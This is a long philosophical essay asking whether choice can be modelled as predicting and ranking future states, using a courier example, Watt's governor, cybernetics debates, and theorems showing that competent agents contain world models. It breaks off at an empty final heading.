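# Can a decision be modelled as information processing that selects among predicted future states?

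## The claim, its parts, and the objection to it

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, from taking a bus to entering politics. The agent who makes these choices is an entity, usually a person, that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines as capable of deliberation and action. Some theories in this and neighbouring fields treat deciding as information processing. In these theories, the agent uses a model of how the world works to predict what would follow from each available act, compares the predictions with what it wants, and acts on the result. Critics reply that this leaves out what needs explaining, which is why the agent carries out one option rather than another.

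The claim has four steps. The agent:

1. lists its options, meaning the acts it treats as open to it at the time;
2. predicts for each option the state that would follow, a state being a way the world (or the modelled part of it) can be at one time;
3. ranks the predictions against a target state or some other standard;
4. carries out the option at the top.

A courier has to take a parcel across town. The short road takes 10 minutes with probability 0.7 and, in a jam, 40 minutes with probability 0.3. The long road always takes 25 minutes. A courier who wants the lowest mean time takes the short road, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 minutes. If the customer refuses parcels after 30 minutes, the long road is better because it always meets the deadline, while the short road meets it with probability 0.7. Predictions alone don't determine the choice, since two couriers could agree on all of them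 and still take different roads if one wanted the lowest mean time and the other wanted the best chance of meeting the deadline.

### The parts, with a number for each

An agent's transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ for each present state s and act a. For the courier, T(arrival after 10 minutes | depot, short road) = 0.7. The model contains no preferences, so both couriers can share it.

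A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each act in each state. It describes what an agent does but not how the agent came to do it. The courier who minimises mean time has π(short road | depot) = 1, and so does a colleague who takes the short road every morning without thinking.

Preferences enter through a utility function u, which gives each state a number, higher for what the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by the transition model:

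EU(a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · u(s′)

If utility is minus the number of minutes, the short road scores −19 and the long road −25. If utility is 1 for a parcel on time and 0 for a late one, the short road scores 0.7 and the long road 1.0.

"Information" needs more care, because in ordinary speech it means something like useful news. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed a narrower concept for the engineering of noisy channels. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty in a probability distribution:

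H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The short road's travel time has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the long road's has none. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose a radio bulletin reports whether the short road has a jam, and is right nine times in ten whether or not there is one. It carries 0.46 bits about the travel time. The courier who minimises mean time takes the long road when the bulletin reports a jam and the short road otherwise, which cuts her average from 19 minutes to 16. The courier with the deadline gains nothing from the same 0.46 bits. Even after a report of a clear road, his probability of arriving on time by the short road is 0.95, still short of certainty, so he takes the long road whatever he hears.

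Relative entropy measures how far one distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose the courier's firm sets a target distribution of 90 per cent of parcels on time and 10 per cent late. The short road's prediction (70 and 30) differs from the target by 0.22 bits and the long road's (100 and 0) by 0.15, so the long road is closer. But the measure is not symmetric. Swapping the target and prediction changes the short road's figure to 0.17 bits and makes the long road's infinite, because late parcels have a probability of 10 per cent in the target and zero in the long road's prediction. "Compare the prediction with the target" could therefore mean more than one operation, which matters for theories that rewrite value as probability.

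### Behaving as if, and having the parts

The four-step claim has two readings. On the as-if reading, the agent behaves as if it went through the steps. On the mechanism reading, it has internal parts that carry them out.

The best-known results in decision theory support the as-if reading. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent with preferences over lotteries, options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and imposed four conditions:

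- completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: the comparisons contain no loops;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

They proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if some utility function exists on which its preferences maximise expected utility.

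The courier example shows how such a function can be derived from choices. On a scale where arriving after 40 minutes has value 0 and arriving after 10 minutes has value 1, the utility of a certain 25-minute trip is the chance of the 10-minute trip that would make a gamble between the two equally good. For the courier who cares about mean time, that chance is 0.5, so she prefers the short road, which has utility 0.7. The courier with the deadline would accept no chance below 1, so he prefers the certain 25 minutes. Both couriers could give these answers without calculating anything.

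Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. From six axioms about preferences between acts he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function, which theorists usually interpret as the agent's beliefs. (Savage's "state" is a feature of the world outside the agent's control, such as whether there is a jam. The predicted state in step 2 is closer to what he called an outcome.)

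The as-if reading can fail, as a problem due to Maurice Allais shows. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between two draws from 100 tickets, one with 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and the other with 33 that pay $2,500, the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain sum in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. If u is utility, the certain sum has the higher expected utility only if 0.34 u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring the 33 tickets requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices. A theorist can restore the fit by counting regret at losing a sure thing as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that if theorists may redescribe the outcomes whenever choices don't fit the theory,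 the theory no longer rules anything out.

Even where the fit holds, it settles little about what is inside the agent. In Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, the same preference ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. The nature of preference is also disputed, since many economists treat a preference as a pattern of choice, whereas most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains the choice. Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) favours psychologically real utilities and degrees of belief for describing agents, but holds that normative work needs the behavioural interpretation. Thoma's *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (2021) goes further and defends the behavioural interpretation even for people who want everyday psychological explanations. Meacham and Weisberg's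 *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) denies that representation theorems can serve as the theory's foundations.

If "she preferred the short road" only means that she was disposed to take it, the ranking in step 3 cannot explain the act in step 4. The four-step claim therefore needs the mechanism reading to explain anything.

Moscati (2024) criticises that reading in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, arguing that the mechanisms in several leading models of choice are too demanding for actual people to carry out, whether consciously or unconsciously. This seems right about the arithmetic, but it seems to count less against the order of the steps. For example, a courier who thinks "usually quicker, but I can't risk it today" has predicted outcomes and compared them without multiplying anything.

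Habit is arguably the more serious rival. The lecture notes *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?* describe a view on which two processes control action. A goal-directed process represents what an act would cause and how much the agent currently values that result. In a habitual process, past reward has strengthened a link between a situation and an act, so that the situation alone triggers the act. After ten years of quick trips, a courier could take the short road without predicting anything, just as a steam governor holds an engine near its set speed without prediction. If she heard one morning that roadworks had closed the road, she would change her route before setting out if she were predicting, but might still turn towards the closed road if she were acting out of habit.

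Behaviour under change is thus much better evidence of inner parts than behaviour in a single choice. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a related theorem about regret, the shortfall between an agent's results and the best available. Any agent that keeps its regret within a bound across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever generates its data. The slides for *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* list two other sufficient conditions: rational preferences over interventions, and bounded regret across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goal-directed tasks. These results partly support the mechanism reading over the as-if reading. They establish that the agent has the model needed for step 2, but leave open how it ranks the predictions and how that ranking leads to an act.

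### Planning as a mirror of the future

A bold version of the mechanism reading appears in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum used by many AI alignment researchers. According to the post, planning has the same structure as perception. When light reaches the eye, the brain works backwards from the image to the objects that produced it, and then to whatever produced those objects. When an agent plans, it pictures a target state of the world and works backwards through the causes that would bring it about until it reaches actions of its own.

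An agent can bring about the world it imagines only through its acts. The author therefore describes planning as compression, in which the agent generates a whole target world-state and reduces it to the acts that would produce it, and compares this to the information-bottleneck method, which discards as much as possible of one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. The courier, for example, reduces the picture of a parcel in the customer's hands by half past ten to "turn right out of the depot".

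The author acknowledges that the idea might be "a fake framework, a probably-wrong mechanistic model, or a legitimate insight". A perfect mirror would have to be at least as big as the universe, and an agent that modelled itself would run into an infinite regress, so real agents can only approximate one. The author also equates maximising expected utility with minimising the cross-entropy between a target distribution and the real one (cross-entropy is relative entropy plus the entropy of one of the two distributions). A reader's comment under the post points out that the version that matches expected utility puts as much probability as possible on the single most favoured outcome, instead of making the world resemble the target. A courier who maximised in this way, given the firm's 90-and-10 target, would try never to be late.

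The post also quotes Scott Garrabrant, who calls agency "time travel" because the consequence of an act seems to cause it. The actual cause is the agent's prediction of that consequence, which exists before the act and can produce it even if the prediction turns out to be false.

Working backwards also may not give a single answer. If the courier's target is just "parcel delivered", both roads are certain to lead to it, so the inversion returns two acts. Another comment on the post drops the structure of time and leaves an agent with a set of physically possible policies, of which "it must pick one", but the critics want that picking explained.

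### Three questions in one objection

The objection that prediction does not explain choice takes several forms and does not come from any single author. Much of the disagreement about it arises because people answer one form when their opponents meant another. The courier's case shows the difference between three of them.

The ranking question is why this option comes out above the others. The forecasts cannot explain the ranking, because they are the same for both couriers. The utility function can, but a critic may then ask where it came from. Expected utility theory does not explain that, because it tests whether an agent's preferences are consistent and sets aside whether they are worth having. A defender of the four-step claim can accept this limit, provided the standard that the utility function represents is a real part of the agent with a history of its own, such as a firm's deadline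 or a dislike of waiting. If the only evidence for the standard is the choice itself, the explanation is circular.

Suppose the courier has finished ranking the roads, with 19 minutes for the short one and 25 for the long one. The commitment question is what turns a ranking into one act and stops the rival acts, so that the van starts down the short road and the courier neither deliberates further nor sets off towards the long one. Step 4 names this transition without describing it. The gap is easy to see in Jeffrey's theory, which treats acts as propositions that the agent ranks much as she ranks the possible weather at the weekend. Preferring sunshine does not make it likely. Acts differ from weather only in that the agent has the power to make them true, and the theory takes that power for granted. The gap widens if the figure for the jam is 60 minutes instead of 40, because both roads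 then average 25 minutes and the ranking no longer singles out an act, yet the courier still takes one of them.

The authorship question is what makes an outcome the agent's own choice rather than just an event inside the agent. If the firm sets the deadline, a navigation program ranks the roads, and the courier follows the program's directions, all four steps have taken place, but it is doubtful that the courier chose the road. If the program ran in the courier's head instead, a defender of the claim would say that the courier did choose, because choosing just is this process running on the agent's own model and target. A critic would say that only the location of the process has changed, but would then have to explain what else a choice requires.

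An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. A coin toss would let the courier choose a road when the two tie at 25 minutes, but it would give her no reason to think that road was better. Whether the choice was hers would depend on something else, perhaps on her having decided to toss the coin.

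## How a steam governor and a homing torpedo reach a target without predicting it

The four-step claim makes prediction and comparison necessary parts of deciding. Some devices reach a target without predicting anything, so they help show what prediction adds. The best known is the governor James Watt designed in 1788, which holds a steam engine near a set speed as the boiler pressure and load change. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, explains how it works. The engine turns a vertical shaft with a metal ball on each side. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve lets in more steam.

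Engineers call this negative feedback, because the device's effect on the engine returns to the device and opposes whatever change is under way. They describe such a loop with four quantities:

- the reference value is the speed to be held, say 100 revolutions per minute;
- the measured value is the engine's present speed;
- the error is the reference value minus the measured value;
- the correction is the change that the device makes in response to the error.

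Suppose a mill disconnects some of its looms, and the lighter load lets the engine race to 120. The error is −20. A simplified governor that acts once a second, and changes the speed by half the error each time, brings the engine to 110, then to 105, and after four seconds to about 101. A stronger correction can make things worse:

| Seconds | Correction of 0.5 × error | Correction of 1.5 × error | Correction of 2.5 × error |
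|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 145 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 97.5 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 101.25 | 101.25 | 201.25 |

If the governor corrects by one and a half times the error, the engine swings past its set speed of 100 and back but still settles. If it corrects by two and a half times the error, each correction makes the next error larger, and the engine never settles.

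The governor has two of the parts in the four-step claim, a target (100 revolutions) and an act (moving the valve). It has no list of options and no predicted states. It responds to the gap between the target and the present speed, and nothing in it corresponds to the speed that would follow if the valve moved the other way. The questions of ranking and commitment hardly arise, because each error produces exactly one correction and there are no others to rank or stop. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models, because the governor copes with only a few disturbances to a single quantity.

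### Purpose as error correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow built a general account of purpose on loops of this kind. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow studied what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, leaving aside its internal structure. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no such final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A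 torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism differs because, in their view, its purpose is intrinsic to the machine.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and supported the idea with an example from voluntary action. A person who lifts a glass of water selects the purpose, and the muscles then contract in the right order without separate commands. On this picture, feedback can explain how a purpose guides the hand's movements, but the commitment question remains, now about what sets the purpose.

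Feedback can also fail, as in the last column of the table. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, turns back too hard and swings wider and wider until it misses. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When these patients lift a glass to their mouth, their hands shake more and more as it gets closer.

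They then divided feedback into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba just follows the source to which it reacts, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A torpedo can use either kind. Suppose a ship is one nautical mile away and moving at 18 knots, at right angles to the line between them, while the torpedo runs at 30 knots. If the torpedo always points at the ship's present position, it follows a curve and hits after about 3.1 minutes. If it extrapolates the ship's course and steers straight for the meeting point, it hits after 2.5 minutes.

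This kind of prediction still falls short of step 2. The faster torpedo forecasts the ship's path, but it does not forecast the outcomes of several courses it could take and then compare them. Throwing a stone at a moving target comes closer. Rosenblueth and colleagues called it second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee both the stone's path and the target's. But a thrower could foresee both paths while considering only one throw.

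The 1943 paper also removed an old obstacle to talking about purpose in science. Teleology, explaining things by their ends, had lost credibility because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. In a feedback loop, the present error causes the present correction, so nothing has to act backwards in time. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about people looking for their car keys, who rely on past experience, not a future event.

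### Taylor's objections and the missing ship

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also noted that the paper he was criticising never defines "correlation", and took the word to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a correlation with the wall, and an observer could call the wall its goal.

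Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if sensors and mechanical controls steered the car instead of a driver. They were also willing to accept simple cases, such as a magnetic compass, as purposeful.

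In a rejoinder, Taylor argued that an observer cannot pick out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he explained purpose through desire and belief instead. The car example seems to me to partly support both sides. One description can fit the motion of both cars, and an observer could use it to predict where either will turn next. But the example doesn't explain why the man is the target, which would involve the driver's motives in one car and the settings of the controls in the other.

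The rejoinder also raised the problem of the missing goal-object. In the 1943 account, signals from the goal guide the behaviour, but a torpedo can search for a ship that has left or never existed. The torpedo then receives no signals from the ship and has no relation to it, although it still seems right to say it is seeking a ship.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, examines the problem through an example from Israel Scheffler. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but nothing comes out. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. Saying that the cat would catch a mouse if one came out doesn't identify its goal, for two reasons. The cat's owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared, and the cat would then abandon the mouse even though it had been waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared,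 but cream isn't the goal of its crouching. Adding "provided that nothing gets in the way" doesn't help unless someone can list the obstacles, and defining an obstacle as whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse makes the condition trivial.

Some defenders of the feedback account argue that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby finds it hard to see how such simple systems could literally represent anything, and considers instead that goal-directedness may be a real property that no description of behaviour can replace.

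An internal reference signal solves part of the problem. Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side and turns towards the side with the louder signal. Its reference value is a difference of zero between the two signals. The torpedo can compare the actual difference with zero even in an empty sea, since both values are inside it. A reference value also identifies the target of a device that keeps missing it. The governor that corrects by two and a half times the error never settles at 100, but 100 is still its target because that is the only speed at which it would make no correction.

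But this signal specifies a sensor reading, not an object in the world. A noisy decoy produces the right reading as well as a ship does, so a torpedo that steers into the decoy has reduced its error to zero even though the crew wanted it to hit a ship. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin accepts something like this for living things, describing organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. An inner representation of a mouse would distinguish the cat's waiting for a mouse from its waiting for cream, but that representation would have to contain much more information than a single number.

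We can also apply the word "target" too broadly. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, and the force on it is zero only there. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, excluded such cases by requiring that the controlling parts could vary independently. When a governor is disconnected from its engine, its balls can be in any position at any engine speed. But the laws of motion tie the restoring force on the ball in the bowl to its displacement, so there is no separate controller to disconnect.

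### Van Gelder's two governors

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that control needs no representation. He contrasted Watt's device with an imaginary computational governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a change to the valve, makes the change and starts again. Watt's device has no such stages. The angle of its arms continuously affects the engine through the valve, and the engine continuously affects how the angle changes. Differential equations describe the two together, and the pair settles at a constant speed and arm angle. On this view, the division into measured value, error and correction fits the imaginary governor better than the real one.

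Van Gelder then argued that utility theories, when they serve as accounts of how people decide, resemble the computational governor. The agent gathers information, calculates expected utilities and then acts, and nothing in the theory constrains how long each stage takes. He made three complaints:

- the theories do not explain the motives that give an outcome its utility;
- they treat utilities as fixed, and so cannot explain well why preferences change;
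- they have no serious account of deliberation, with its wavering and distress, or of how the time a person spends deliberating relates to the choice.

His alternative was a model by the psychologist James Townsend in which, for instance, hunger, distance from food and eating continuously affect one another. A hungry person moves towards food and eats, which reduces the hunger and so changes how the person moves next.

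Van Gelder was asking which description explains the process, not which ones fit the behaviour. A computer can solve differential equations too, and a utility function can be as complicated as anyone likes, but neither point answers his question.

A better reply is that the engine's speed acts on the governor's balls at every moment, so the device never needs a stand-in for it. The courier in the depot has no such contact with a jam two miles away, let alone with the delay she would face if she drove into it. Something inside her has to stand in for the jam and the delay for them to affect which way she turns. The governor therefore shows that some control works without prediction, but it gives little reason to think that choosing a road does. Even in Watt's device, the angle of the arms carries information, in Shannon's sense, about the engine's speed, though calling that a representation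 may stretch the word.

The complaint about time is harder to answer. The courier's figures of 19 and 25 minutes are the same whether she decides at once or wavers for an hour, and nothing in the four steps explains the difference. A defender of the claim could add a theory of how long each step takes and when the next begins. That would partly answer the commitment question too, since deliberation has to end before the van can leave.

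### Comparing candidates or steering one path

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes selection from control. A selection process generates candidates, evaluates each and keeps the best. For example, a dancer might learn six dances, perform them all for a coach and keep the coach's favourite. A control process steers along a single trajectory and cannot go back and try another. A governor uses control without selection, because the engine has only one history and the valve can only affect what comes next.

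The four-step claim combines the two. The courier is like a controller in that she will make only one trip, but she compares two trips before she sets out. Prediction gives her candidates she can evaluate without driving them, though her model may be wrong about the traffic.

Another definition, from Alex Flint, also an alignment researcher, covers both kinds of process. He describes an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, even if it is disturbed on the way. A governed engine qualifies if it returns to about 100 revolutions from anywhere between, say, 60 and 140. A rock that stays wherever it lies does not qualify, because its target set would include all its possible positions.

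If probability is the measure of size, the target set is large rather than "small" once the governor is running, because the engine is nearly always close to 100. The set is small only relative to what the engine would do without a governor, and that comparison depends on someone's model of the ungoverned engine. Flint's definition is useful for recognising that a system reliably reaches a target set, but not for telling whether the system compared alternatives on the way.

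### A picture of the goal instead of a score

Some critics of utility functions think that much human action is more like steering than comparing options. *On Goal-Models*, a forum post discussed in 2026, proposes that an agent's goal is the same type of model as its world-model, but represents how the agent wants the world to be. The author admits that the idea is undeveloped, partly because it isn't clear what a world-model is. The post describes goal-models as "local but deep" and utility functions as "global but shallow", because utility functions cover every possible state but usually on the basis of a few simple features.

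The post gives the example of someone building a great cathedral. The builder has a sense of how the parts should fit together and keeps working towards it, but might be unable to say how far a given building falls short, or what probability of getting one cathedral would be worth a different probability of getting another. In the same way, a rocket tracking a target checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on the left or on the right.

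This is plausible for an agent that is already close to its goal, but the courier's choice is harder to explain this way. If she cares about mean time, she has to weigh a 30 per cent risk of a long delay against a likely saving of 15 minutes, and she can't get the weights from picturing the parcel in the customer's hands. The post concedes something similar for a student who hopes to run a large company. The student is so far from the goal that steering gives little guidance, so they have to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

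A commenter compares a utility function to a table of inputs and outputs, and a goal-model to the program that produces the table. Two agents could then have the same preferences but different internal goals, which is another way to separate the as-if reading from the mechanism reading. The commenter adds that a goal-model might yield only a partial ordering, covering the situations in which the agent has to act.

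Another comment describes an agent that has a target and a predictive model but no ranking. A decision transformer learns to predict records of past behaviour. To make it act, users specify a result, such as winning a game, and sample the actions that the model predicts in records with that result. The commenter warns that it does not reliably pick the act most likely to bring the result about. For example, suppose the courier firm's drivers took the short road on 90 per cent of past trips and arrived on time on 70 per cent of those, while the other 10 per cent took the long road and were all on time. Of the trips that ended on time, 63 in every 73 used the short road. An agent that copied the punctual trips would therefore take the short road about 86 per cent of the time, although the long road is always on time. Step 3 therefore takes more than a forecast and a target, because the agent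 also has to work out what would happen if it took each option.

### Where the target comes from

Neither feedback nor a goal-model explains why the agent has one target rather than another. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, observes that early cybernetics left it unclear how feedback systems represent a purpose and where the purpose comes from. For simple devices, the purpose comes from the people who set them. A plumber sets the water level in a toilet cistern by moving the float along its arm, and a crew aims a torpedo before launching it.

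People seem to set at least some of their own targets, and *On Goal-Models* suggests how. Choosing among goals, as a musician chooses an instrument, requires criteria, and the post traces these to another control process. People have pictures of themselves ("I'm a good person", "I'm successful") and choose goals and plans that keep those pictures true. A commenter describes a similar hierarchy, in which wanting to see one's family leads to a decision to go to Chicago, which leads to booking a flight. Trouble with the flight can make the person reconsider the trip.

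Another commenter asked where the identities come from. One answer was that new identities fit better with earlier ones, and that the series ultimately depends on which experiences the brain rewarded in the past. This may well be true as history, but it is a different kind of explanation. A history of rewards can give a person a standard they never compared with any other, so it could explain the ranking without answering the authorship question.

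Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, end the series in the organism itself. They treat goals as temporary attractors, patterns towards which an organism's sensing and movement tend, and link them through chains of means and ends to how the organism maintains its own organisation. On this account, a cat has a kind of reason to wait at a mousehole that a torpedo lacks. The account helps less with the two couriers, because a person could stay alive and healthy equally well by caring about the mean time or about the deadline.

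## A planning program that compares predicted outcomes

Some programs carry out all four steps of the claim in code that anyone can inspect, unlike governors and torpedoes, which reach their targets without comparing options. Suppose the courier firm lets such a program control its van. From the depot, the van can turn left to a bridge or right to a tunnel. At the bridge it can go straight on to the station, where a delivery pays 10, or turn off to the harbour, where a delivery pays 5. The tunnel leads only to the market, where a delivery pays 7. The van makes one delivery a day, and every turn leads where the map shows.

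A look-ahead program stores the transition model and the payments, and works out what each act is worth when it has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [u(s′) + max_b Q(s′, b)]

Here u(s′) is the payment at the next place, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the value of the best act from there, or 0 if the trip has ended. This extends expected utility to trips of more than one step. The program calculates backwards from the customers. At the bridge, going straight on is worth 10 and turning off is worth 5, so reaching the bridge is worth 10. Reaching the tunnel is worth 7. Turning left at the depot is therefore worth 10 and turning right is worth 7, so the van turns left.

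The program ranks left above the other act because of the map and the payments, and it commits to left because it sends only the act with the highest number to the steering. The authorship question is harder to answer, because the firm set the payments and a programmer wrote the rule.

### Three programs, one route

A program can drive the same route without a map by keeping a table with one value for each act in each place: 10 for left and 7 for right at the depot, 10 for straight on and 5 for turning off at the bridge. At each junction it takes the act with the higher value. It can learn these values by trial and error, without using transition probabilities. After each move, it shifts the act's value part of the way towards the sum of the payment it has just received and the highest value in the table for the place it has reached.

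A third design, the successor representation, stores predictions of where the van will go but not the steps in between. For each act, the program records how many times it predicts the van will visit each place during the rest of the trip. For a left turn at the depot, it records one visit to the bridge, one to the station and none anywhere else. To value an act, the program multiplies the number of visits to each place by the payment there and adds the results, which again gives 10 for left and 7 for right.

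All three programs turn left at the depot and go straight on at the bridge, so the van's route doesn't reveal which program is driving. The differences appear when something changes. Suppose the firm sends the program a message overnight, before the van sets out. In one version, the station's payment has fallen from 10 to 2. In the other, the payments are the same but the road from the bridge to the station has closed, so going straight on leads to a dead end that pays nothing.

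| Design | Before the message | Station pays 2 | Road to station closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | left (10 against 7) | right (5 against 7) | right (5 against 7) |
| Stored values | left (10 against 7) | left (10 against 7) | left (10 against 7) |
| Successor representation | left (10 against 7) | right (2 against 7) | left (10 against 7) |

Only the look-ahead program adapts immediately to both changes. It recalculates from the new map or the new payments and finds that the bridge is now worth only the 5 it can earn at the harbour. The program with a successor representation adapts to the new payment because it multiplies its stored visits by that payment. It does not adapt to the closure, because its record for a left turn at the depot still includes a visit to the station.

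The program with stored values misses both changes because its table has no entry for a payment or a road. It has to learn from poor results. If it shifts a value halfway to the new figure each time, its value for turning left is still 10 after the first day of lower payments, then 8 after the second and 6.5 after the third. On the fourth day it turns right.

Another weakness of the successor representation is that its stored visits are accurate only if the van keeps making the same choices at later junctions. Suppose the market paid 4 instead of 7. After the station's payment fell, the best plan would be to turn left and then go to the harbour for 5. But the program's stored visits would still show the van going on to the station, so it would value the left turn at 2 and turn right for 4.

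Two of these programs compare predicted states, though one of them made its predictions earlier and stored them. The program with stored values does not compare predicted states, because its 10 is in a sense a prediction of money, and nothing in the table connects the 10 to the station. Different processes can therefore produce the same choice, and only some fit the four-step claim.

### Learning the map from the agent's answers

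Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem concerned agents that cope with changes to their environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. They assumed a finite number of states, at least two acts, constant transition probabilities, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in and has a deterministic policy, so the same goal and history always lead to the same act.

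A goal in their framework is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve. This condition concerns only competence and includes none of the axioms about consistent preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern or Savage used.

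The proof uses either-or goals to find probabilities from behaviour. The short road from the first courier example is clear with probability 0.7. To find that number, we could give the van a goal it can meet in two ways. It can sound the horn and then make ten trips by the short road of which at most k are clear, or flash the lights and then make ten such trips of which more than k are clear. Its first act commits it to one alternative, and nothing it does later affects how many of the trips are clear. That act therefore shows which alternative is more likely to succeed.

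We then repeat the question with increasing values of k. The chance of at most six clear trips in ten is 0.35, so an optimal agent still flashes the lights when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it switches to the horn when k is 7. Dividing the switching point by the number of trips gives an estimate of 0.7. This estimate is exact partly by luck, since an optimal agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. Longer series of trips would narrow the range.

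A worse agent gives blurrier answers. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick an alternative that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Even then, the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If a transition has a probability of 0.5, and the agent has a failure rate of 0.5 and goals of depth 101 (enough for 50 attempts at the transition), the error is at most 0.1. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the probability is 0.01 and the other figures stay the same, the error could be as large as 0.02, twice the probability. An agent can therefore be fairly competent and still know almost nothing about unlikely transitions.

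Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 acts. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and then queried them. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But these agents were look-ahead planners with explicit models, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an agent's explicit model, but it doesn't show what the method would find in other kinds of agent.

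Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent has only goals it must reach immediately after its first act, its policy puts no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for every such goal. The agent needs only a list of which act is best for each state and each set of target states. That list fits any environment in which all the acts have the same effects, because the acts are then tied for best. The argument doesn't depend on ties, because we could add tiny differences between the acts to match the list and still leave the probabilities almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

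The courier's choice between two roads was a one-step problem. If she wants the best chance of meeting the deadline and takes the long road, we learn that the long road is at least as reliable as the short one, but not whether the short road's chance is 0.7 or 0.2. She doesn't need to know that number to choose, either.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned the assumption of competence across all goals. They considered deterministic policies that depend only on the present state and the goal. If such a policy is less than optimal, then for any failure rate between 0 and 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But the bound becomes tight only as that depth grows, which also makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

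Lu and colleagues therefore gave a guarantee for one transition at a time, based on goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.05 and a depth of 101, their error is at most about 0.02, compared with 0.07 from the general bound above. Part of their error depends on the failure rate and does not shrink with depth, so the general bound is tighter for goals of several thousand steps. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but cannot discover an unknown one. Their most useful point for the four-step claim seems to be that a model can be accurate in some parts and wrong in others. For example, the van's program could be accurate about the bridge and very wrong about the harbour, and still earn 10 every day.

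### Twenty bits from one policy

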